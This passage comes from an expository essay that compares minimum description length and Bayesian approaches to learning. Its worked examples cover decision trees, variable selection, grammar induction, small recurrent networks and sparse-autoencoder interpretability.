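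Suppose a model has a single weight w between −1 and 1, and let its *excess loss* be the extra code length per item compared with the best setting, w = 0. If the excess loss is w², it is below ε for every w within √ε of zero. For ε = 0.0001, these settings fill 1/100 of the range, so specifying that region takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the excess loss is w⁴, it is below the same ε for every w within 0.1 of zero. These settings fill 1/10 of the range, so specifying the region takes only about 3.3 bits.

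In general the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient, which is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. With n items the useful tolerance ε is about 1/n, so the codeword for the hypothesis takes about λ log₂ n bits instead of the usual (k/2) log₂ n. The proof assumes that the true distribution is in the model and that the items are independent.

The code has two parts, so it is neither a Bayesian mixture nor an NML code, but its codewords correspond to a prior that spreads probability evenly over the weights. This prior gives a short codeword to a distribution that many settings of the weights produce. The Jeffreys prior does not, because it spreads probability evenly over distinguishable distributions.

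Watanabe had already shown the purely Bayesian result, that the complexity term in the marginal likelihood is λ ln n to leading order and that the posterior average's expected excess loss on a new item is about λ/n. The prequential identity connects the two, since adding up λ/i over items 1 to n gives about λ ln n. The Bayesian version therefore explains good predictions more fully than the two-part code does.

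Researchers tested the link to compression on Pythia, a family of language models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. They rounded each weight to one of a limited number of values and found the smallest number of values that kept the loss within 0.5 of the original. They estimated λ by sampling weights near the trained ones. Over a long stretch of training, a straight line fitted the relation between this smallest number and λ with an R² of 0.98.

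Both quantities also rise during training, so a good fit along a training run is weaker evidence than a good fit across unrelated models would be. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and the estimates of λ depend on the sampler's settings. A different rounding method gave worse fits, and when weight matrices were factorised instead, the largest model's compressibility levelled off late in training. The experiments measure only how well weights survive compression, not how well the models predict new text.

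### How much did training teach the network?

A prequential code length includes both what the network has learned and noise that no network could predict. Two papers from 2026 try to separate them by subtracting a loss for the final network.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*) define the *excess description length* as the prequential code length of the n training labels minus n times the final network's average loss on test data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* instead subtracts the final network's total loss on the training data, and calls the difference the *prequential regret*. Blier and Ollivier's prequential code for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels is 45.3 kilobits long. Suppose their final network needed 0.35 bits per label on test images and 0.01 on training images. The excess description length would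 then be 27.8 kilobits and the regret 44.8 kilobits.

On random labels the difference is extreme. The prequential code takes about 166 kilobits, and a network that learns nothing also needs 166 for new labels, so the excess description length is about zero. A network that memorises the labels has a training loss near zero, so its regret is the full 166 kilobits. (Its test loss will usually be worse than guessing, which makes the excess description length negative. Donoway and colleagues guarantee an average of at least zero only if training never raises the expected loss on new data.)

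Donoway and colleagues study whether fine-tuning teaches a language model a new skill or brings out one it already has. Bringing out an existing skill should take few bits. In a companion study, they trained small sets of added weights, and performance fell once these had to store too much information. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight for existing skills and more than 1 bit per weight for new ones. Teaching the model multiplication in advance cut the information a related task needed by a factor of 10 to 100. When they shuffled the labels, the excess description length fell to nearly zero.

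Like Blier and Ollivier's, the code is prequential and depends on the training algorithm and the order of the data, so it is neither a Bayesian mixture nor an NML code. Its Bayesian counterpart is the code of a learner who predicts with the posterior average. If the prior is right, the expected number of bits this learner uses beyond those needed to encode the noise equals the *mutual information* between the labels and the hypothesis, which is the average amount by which the labels reduce uncertainty about the hypothesis.

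In one of its explanations, the paper wrongly states that a yes-or-no label can have a mutual information of log₂ m bits with m hypotheses. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the label, which is at most one bit. A single surprising label can still provide more than one bit. If only one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses predicts "yes" and the label is "yes", the label takes 10 bits to encode and identifies the true hypothesis. This happens only once in 1,024 times, so the label provides just 0.011 bits on average.

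*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proves that, on average, the prequential regret is at least as large as a description length for the trained weights. The code for the weights is based on the distribution that training would produce if the images stayed the same and new labels were drawn from the true source. If training involves random choices, bits-back coding recovers the bits used to make them, and the average net length is the mutual information between labels and weights. In Bayesian terms, the distribution of the trained weights acts as the posterior, and its average over label sets acts as the prior. But this prior could not be a belief held before seeing data, because it depends on the unknown source. The proof also needs a condition that cannot be checked directly and that fails when a network underfits or memorises heavily.

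The paper then uses the regret in a *PAC-MDL* bound, which Avrim Blum and John Langford introduced in 2003. Suppose ten of 20 labelled examples are drawn at random for training and the other ten are used for testing. Suppose also that a 3-bit message, together with the inputs, determines labels for all 20 and gets the ten training labels right. If six of the 20 labels were wrong, all six would have to be among the test examples, which has probability 0.0054. This is below 0.05 × 2^(−3) = 0.00625, the failure probability the bound allows for each 3-bit message, so with 95 per cent confidence the message gets at most five of the ten test labels wrong.

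The new bound must also include the bits needed to state which examples went into training, because its distribution over weights depends on that choice. This takes 17.5 bits in the small pool. For every possible split, some set of labels is right on the training half and wrong on the whole test half, and a message that identifies the split also identifies those labels. The bound therefore always allows a network with no training errors to get every test example wrong, even if the regret is zero. The paper's version for random training algorithms has the same problem.

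The evidence for the regret is therefore experimental. In one experiment, 540 image classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes and amounts of regularisation, and the prequential code was computed in 40 growing blocks. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training error, compared with 0.08 for an estimate of the mutual information between the training data and the weights, and 0.72 for the best measure based on the network's internal activity. A plot for 99 networks on CIFAR-100 shows a similarly strong relation, apart from three networks that had barely learned their training data and had a negative regret.

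These correlations are somewhat expected because the regret and the generalisation gap are calculated in similar ways. Each block is unseen data when Alice encodes it, so the regret is the sum of test losses from earlier in training minus the final training loss. The generalisation gap in loss is the final test loss minus that same training loss. Like cross-validation, the regret is useful because it estimates the gap without setting any data aside, but a network with a small regret has already generalised to each new block during training.

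## Arguments for designing learning systems in one language or the other

Valpola treats coding as only a different scale for measuring beliefs, so anyone can turn a method derived from codes into a Bayesian one by changing the scale. If so, the choice of language can't affect what a finished method does. A language can still have *heuristic value* if it helps designers think of methods and notice errors, but they have to weigh this against the questions it leads them to overlook.

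Experiments comparing the two languages are hard to interpret because people who switch from probabilities to codes usually change the prior as well. It helps to ask whether Bayesian inference with the prior implied by the code would have given the same result.

### Codes for structures

Suppose someone wants to predict house prices from some of 20 variables. Each candidate model has coefficients and a *structure*, the set of variables it uses. Grünwald and Roos encode the structure in two steps. They first encode the number of variables, which takes log₂ 21 = 4.39 bits because there are 21 possibilities, from 0 to 20. They then encode which variables these are. There are 1,140 ways to choose three variables out of 20, which takes log₂ 1,140 = 10.15 bits, so a three-variable structure takes 14.5 bits in total. A code that uses one bit per variable to mark whether it is included always takes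 20 bits.

| Variables used | Two-step code, bits | One bit per variable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 20 |
| 1 | 8.7 | 20 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 20 |
| 10 | 21.9 | 20 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 20 |

The 20-bit code treats all subsets alike, but as a prior it is not neutral about the number of variables. It gives a probability of 0.74 to models with eight to 12 variables and about 0.001 to models with exactly three. Someone who expects only a few variables to matter can see from the table that this code wastes bits.

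A Bayesian can derive the same two-step prior from a small hierarchical model in which each variable is relevant with an unknown probability θ, and θ has a uniform prior. The probability of a particular set of three variables is then the average of θ³(1−θ)¹⁷, which is 1/(21 × 1,140), a codelength of 14.5 bits as before. The coding route avoids the integral by encoding how many variables are relevant and then which ones. Grünwald and Roos say that designing priors over discrete structures in this way "comes very naturally". They add that such a code, like a luckiness function, can express a mere hope, here that a few variables will be enough to predict well.

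Searching all subsets becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. A popular substitute, the Lasso, keeps every variable and penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. Grünwald and Roos treat that penalty as a luckiness function. To a Bayesian, it corresponds to a prior density with a sharp peak at zero, and the Lasso estimate is a MAP estimate.

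### A code for decision trees

A decision tree classifies an object by applying a series of tests to it. The running example in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) is a table of 14 Saturday mornings, which lists the weather on each and whether the morning suited some unspecified activity. The receiver knows the weather but not which mornings were suitable. The sender transmits a tree, followed by a list of the mornings it misclassifies.

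The code for a leaf is a 0 followed by one bit for its most common class. The code for a fork is a 1, then the name of the attribute it tests, then the codes for its branches. For the exceptions in a leaf, the sender states how many there are, which can be at most half the objects in the leaf, and then which objects they are. This code for the exceptions is nearly the same as the two-step code for variables. Quinlan and Rivest note that without the limit of one half, the code's length equals the total log loss of Laplace's rule of prediction. That rule comes from a uniform prior, so the length for a leaf is close to a negative log marginal likelihood in bits.

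Here are the lengths for four trees under this code.

| Tree | Bits for the tree | Bits for exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf, always "suitable" | 2.00 | 13.97 | 15.97 |
| Split on humidity | 7.00 | 11.94 | 18.94 |
| Split on outlook | 9.00 | 11.40 | 20.40 |
| Five leaves, no errors | 18.17 | 5.58 | 23.75 |

Quinlan's earlier method measured only how mixed the classes were within the leaves, so it started with outlook and grew the tree with no errors. Counting the bits for the tree reverses the ranking, and the single leaf has the shortest description. Even that takes more than the 14 bits needed to write the column out directly, so 14 mornings are too few to justify any tree. Counting bits also rules out splitting on the morning's number in the table, which sorts the examples perfectly but predicts nothing. That split has 14 branches and needs 28 bits for its leaves alone.

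Quinlan and Rivest thought it easier to work out a code for a tree than to assign the tree a prior probability. That is surely right, but a code that is easy to work out can still imply a poor prior. They compared their method with C4, Quinlan's program, training on two-thirds of each data set and testing on the rest. They also tried counting each bit of the data two or eight times. The table gives the percentage of errors on the test examples.

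| Data set | C4 | MDL | Data bits counted twice | Data bits counted eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothyroid | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Discordant | 1.25 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| LED digits | 28.1 | 26.9 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Credit | 16.1 | 17.4 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
| Endgame | 13.6 | 17.9 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| Prob-Disj | 14.9 | 20.5 | 13.5 | 13.0 |

Plain MDL beat C4 only on the LED digits. On the endgame data it produced a tree with 15 leaves, while C4's trees averaged 62.6, and Quinlan and Rivest acknowledged that MDL's trees for the last two data sets were probably too small. Counting the data bits twice gave a tree with 35 leaves and far fewer errors. They had little theory to justify the doubling, and choosing the best weighting after seeing the test errors would be slightly unfair.

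Doubling the data bits sets the learning rate η to 2, which ranks the trees the same way as halving the tree bits. The halved lengths violate the Kraft inequality, but with finitely many trees, adding the same constant to every length fixes this without changing the ranking. The result is an ordinary MAP choice with a weaker preference for small trees. The difference here came from the prior, which was strong but had looked standard when expressed as code lengths.

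Choosing a single tree also hid a mistake in Quinlan and Rivest's Bayesian interpretation of their method. They assigned every string of t digits the probability ½ × (¼)^t in the typical case, so each extra digit divided the probability by four. The right factor is two, and theirs is larger because their formula spreads probability over strings that never occur as codewords. The same error affects the data bits, so the best tree stays the best, but the odds between trees are squared. The single leaf beats the split on humidity by 2.97 bits, which means odds of about 8 to 1, but their formula gives 61 to 1. Wallace and Jon Patrick corrected the derivation in 1993 and pointed out that the error did not affect the choice of tree. Averaging over trees would have required the correction.

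Wallace and Patrick also removed a waste of bits that Quinlan and Rivest had noticed and tried to fix. Using one bit to mark each node as a leaf or a fork works well for two-way forks, since a binary tree has almost as many forks as leaves. With ten-way forks, about nine nodes in ten are leaves. If the code gives each branch of a ten-way fork a probability of 0.9 of being a leaf, marking ten leaves takes 1.5 bits instead of ten. The fault is just as clear in terms of probability. The one-bit code gives each branch an even chance of being another fork, so a tree that forks once has about one chance in a thousand of being finite.

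*Decision Trees / Classification Trees* notes that such a code also reserves room for trees that would need more attributes than the table has, but this wastes too little probability to matter.

### Keeping more than one tree

*Learning Classification Trees* (Buntine, 1991) compared the minimum-encoding approach with a fully Bayesian one, using reimplementations of C4 and CART, another standard tree program. All the methods grew trees in the same way and differed in what they did next. The comparison used 12 data sets, most in several sizes, with 20 random divisions into training and test examples for each.

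Buntine used four priors over trees. The weakest gave every tree the same probability, and the strongest was the code-based prior of the MDL literature. Picking the single most probable tree did better than C4 and CART on some problems and worse on others, and the result was "unduly sensitive" to the prior. Buntine blamed the minimum-encoding methods for the same weakness, since their users adopt the strongest prior without choosing it. Medical records, which contain many irrelevant measurements, probably suit such a prior. The LED problem, in which a faulty display shows a digit and every segment carries some information, probably doesn't. (The paper says in one place that these methods prune too much and in another that they prune too little. The first must be what Buntine meant, because the remedy mentioned each time is a larger tree.)

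*Smoothing* is one way to use more than one tree. It predicts an example's class by combining the class proportions at every node on the example's path from root to leaf, weighting each node by the posterior probability that the tree should have stopped there. This averages over every way of pruning the tree, in time proportional to the tree's size. Buntine's second method kept several tests at a node whenever their posterior probabilities were close, and averaged over all the resulting trees. With the flat prior, it was the only method that consistently gave the best predictions, sometimes by two percentage points or more when the program looked two tests ahead, but it could take ten times as much time and memory.

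The advantage may not come from averaging alone, because a mixture of trees can represent patterns that no single tree can, as Buntine acknowledges. C4 and CART also caught up as the samples grew. Where a stronger preference for small trees suited the data, smoothing a single tree often did as well as the simpler version of averaging.

In this test, the prior mattered, and so did the decision to keep one tree or many. Either language allows both options, but describing the goal as "the shortest message" draws attention to the one tree in the message, while thinking in terms of a posterior makes it seem odd to discard the other trees.

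### What probabilities make easier

MacKay saw no apparent advantage in MDL over working directly with probabilities, but in the chapter *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* he called it a "pedagogical tool". He wrote that description lengths are useful for motivating priors and that different ways of dividing up a message give insight into modelling.

An example from the same chapter shows why MacKay preferred to work with probabilities directly. A picture shows a tree with a box sticking out on both sides of the trunk. There could be one box behind the tree, or two of the same height and colour side by side. MacKay allows 20 possible values each for a box's position, width and height, and 16 colours. One box matches the picture with probability 1/20³ × 1/16, or 17.0 bits. Two boxes need twice as many values, plus a statement of which box is nearer. The trunk hides some of these details,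 so one measurement of each box could take any of ten values, and either box could be nearer. Adding up the probabilities of all the arrangements that fit gives 27.3 bits, so the odds are 1,280 to 1 in favour of one box.

A sender using a plain two-part message would have to name one of those 200 arrangements, which takes 34.9 bits and raises the apparent odds to 256,000 to 1. Bits-back coding recovers the difference, but the sender has to notice it first, whereas someone adding up probabilities includes all 200 arrangements automatically.

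MacKay separates inference from decisions, which need a loss function. Code lengths have no obvious place for one. Suppose a lender loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. It should lend only if the chance of default is below one in six. A decision tree may label an applicant "accept" because 70 per cent of similar borrowers repaid, but the 30 per cent default rate would make that a bad loan. The code for exceptions uses the same number of bits for wrongly accepting someone as for wrongly refusing them. Buntine's trees give class probabilities, so the lender can apply any loss function. An MDL user could also read probabilities off the leaves, but the aim of a short message gives no reason to do so.

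Bayesian modellers also often use hierarchical priors. The comments on *Against parsimony, again*, a post on Gelman's blog, discuss a regression with 100 possible predictors. One can select the best five, or keep all 100 and use a hierarchical prior to shrink their coefficients by an amount learned from the data. Gelman prefers the second because every predictor probably matters a little, but he admits that selection may work better in practice until the methods improve. The statistician Radford Neal adds that people confuse a belief about the true relationship with a belief about the best predictor from a small sample. If 100 jagged curves all fit the data but are each off by about one unit elsewhere, with unrelated errors, their average is off by only about a tenth of a unit. A prior that favours complicated functions can therefore give smooth predictions.

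Grünwald joined the discussion and agreed about averaging, but credited good predictions to universal codes, of which Bayesian mixtures are only one kind.

The most ambitious Bayesian argument is about coherence. In *Parsimonious Inference*, Duersch and Catanach (2021) rely on the physicist Richard Cox's 1946 result that degrees of belief consistent with ordinary logic must obey the laws of probability. They conclude that inference should keep many explanations, weighted by plausibility, instead of searching for one that matches the data. Their example of the wrong approach is a degree-20 polynomial fitted to 12 points by gradient descent and stopped when its error on held-out data is lowest. Even when 1,000 extra points are used to decide when to stop, the curves bend to hit the few training points, so the fit implies unjustified confidence.

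Like Solomonoff's objection to predicting from a single program, this counts against picking one hypothesis but not against using codes. Duersch and Catanach build a prior over models from the lengths of the models' descriptions, and then average over the models. They need such a prior because coherence does not determine which prior to start from. A model with 21 coefficients fitted to 12 data points has, to a first approximation, at least nine directions in which the coefficients can change without affecting the fit, and in those directions the prior alone determines the posterior.

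### Grammars

The two approaches have coexisted for decades in *grammar induction*, which means working out the rules of a language from examples. Given the strings ab, aabb and aaabbb, a grammar might list just those three strings or allow any sequence of a's and b's. It might also define a string as either ab or another valid string with an a before it and a b after it, which gives equal numbers of each letter.

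We can code each of these grammars as a sequence of symbols from a set of five: a, b, S (for "another string"), a bar between alternatives, and a full stop. Each symbol takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Suppose that a grammar's alternatives are equally probable.

| Grammar | Written as | Bits for the grammar | Bits for the three strings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | ab\|aabb\|aaabbb. | 34.8 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
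| Any sequence | aS\|bS\|. | 16.3 | 23.8 | 40.0 |
| Matching numbers | ab\|aSb. | 16.3 | 6.0 | 22.3 |

The third grammar gives the shortest total description, by 17 bits. A Bayesian whose prior divides by five for each extra symbol also chooses it, with odds of about 165,000 to 1 over the list. This preference comes entirely from the prior. The strings are slightly more probable under the list, so a Bayesian who gave the three grammars equal priors would choose the list.

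Abudy, Well and colleagues cite both MDL and Bayesian grammar learners, from the 1960s onwards. They say that only MDL-based programs have so far learned adult-like rules of phonology, the sound patterns of a language, from examples alone. Two of these researchers helped build those programs. This is some evidence that thinking about codes helps people design useful learners, but it doesn't show that a Bayesian learner with the same prior would fail.

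### Small networks and exact rules

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) compared ways of preventing overfitting on six artificial languages. These included matching a's and b's, nested brackets, sums with brackets and a toy version of English. For each language they had a "golden" network, a small recurrent network (one that reads symbols one at a time and keeps a memory) that gives the right probability to every next symbol. They put this network into a population of candidates and ran an evolutionary search, which changed the networks at random and kept those with better scores.

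All the scores included the loss on the training strings. One added the number of bits needed to describe the network. The others added the sum of the absolute weights (L1), the sum of the squared weights (L2) or nothing. Networks scored with no penalty could not grow beyond three times the golden network's length. The table shows the percentage by which the final network's code length for test strings exceeded the best possible.

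| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a's and b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Matching a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

(The test sets are finite, so a figure slightly below zero doesn't mean that a network is better than perfect.)

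When the search could change the weights but not the wiring, all the methods stayed within 1.3 per cent on the first three languages. On the other three, description length stayed within 0.8 per cent, while the L2 figures ranged from 5.1 to 39.3 per cent.

In Bayesian terms, each of these methods is a MAP estimate or close to one, so the test compares priors, which for L1 and L2 are densities over the weights. But thinking in terms of codes suggested the winning prior. Abudy and colleagues asked how much information a weight can carry, and saw that a small weight with many digits can hold a lot, even a whole training set. They write weights as fractions, so 0.1 is 1/10 and has a short code, while 0.02234 is 1117/50,000 and has a long one. L1 and L2 treat 0.02234 as simpler because it is smaller, an old confusion of density with probability that counting bits exposed again.

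The evidence has gaps. In a separate test with gradient descent, Abudy and colleagues used a single strength setting for the L1 and L2 penalties. Both penalties did worse than no penalty on all three languages tested, which suggests the setting was poor. The test left out description length because it doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can't minimise it. The main experiments needed 252 processor cores for up to two days, used one random seed, and included no method that averages over networks.

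The right network did not always have the shortest description. For two kinds of bracket, the golden network took 579 bits to describe and the training strings took another 2,122. The search replaced it with a network that took 327 bits, with 2,130 for the strings. This saved 243 bits in total but made the test predictions 2 per cent worse. In toy English, the network that the search chose saved 457 bits but gave a probability of zero to something the language allows. Averaging over the networks wouldn't help in either case, because even a gap of 243 bits leaves the golden network with a negligible posterior probability. A more efficient code for networks, or more training strings, might help.

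In earlier work in the same line, *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Lan, Geyer and colleagues searched for small networks and found some that handle addition and several counting languages. These networks were simple enough for them to prove correct on every input, however long. The same method failed on strings with two kinds of bracket, and Abudy and colleagues attribute this to the search.

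Large models are further from this ideal. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the usual ways of making networks compressible, such as rounding the weights or restricting them to a small subspace, leave a gap between practice and the theory of shortest programs. Its aim is to find description lengths for transformers, the networks behind language models, that would reward capturing any regularity, assuming perfect optimisation. The evolutionary searches show that perfect optimisation is hard even for tiny networks.

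### Explaining a network in few bits

Researchers have also applied description length to *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which represents a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The aim is for each feature to mean something to a person, such as "this text is in French". People's ratings of the features are slow to collect and can't guide training directly, so researchers usually minimise the number of active features instead.

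*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes minimising the length of the explanation, and finds that this usually, but not always, agrees with minimising the number of active features. Under the code for choosing variables, naming six active features from a dictionary of 1,000 takes 50 bits, and naming five from a dictionary of a million takes 93. If the strength of each active feature takes another 8 bits, the totals are 98 and 133, so the explanation with fewer features is longer. In the extreme case, a dictionary could hold one feature for every example in the training data. Each example would then need only one feature, but the features would show nothing about what the examples have in common.

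The paper tests this on the MNIST digits by choosing the autoencoder with the shortest description. It reports that the results are more intuitive where the two aims diverge. It also requires that people be able to interpret each feature separately and add up the meanings. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the same measure, which it calls conciseness, as one of several virtues of an explanation.

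A Bayesian can translate all of this into a prior over sets of active features. Counting features amounts to a different prior, one that ignores the size of the dictionary, so the prior has changed here too. But the coding language suits this problem better than it suits most, because an explanation is a message from one person to another. The bits measure the length of that message for a reader who already knows the whole dictionary, so they leave out most of the work, which is learning what a million features mean.
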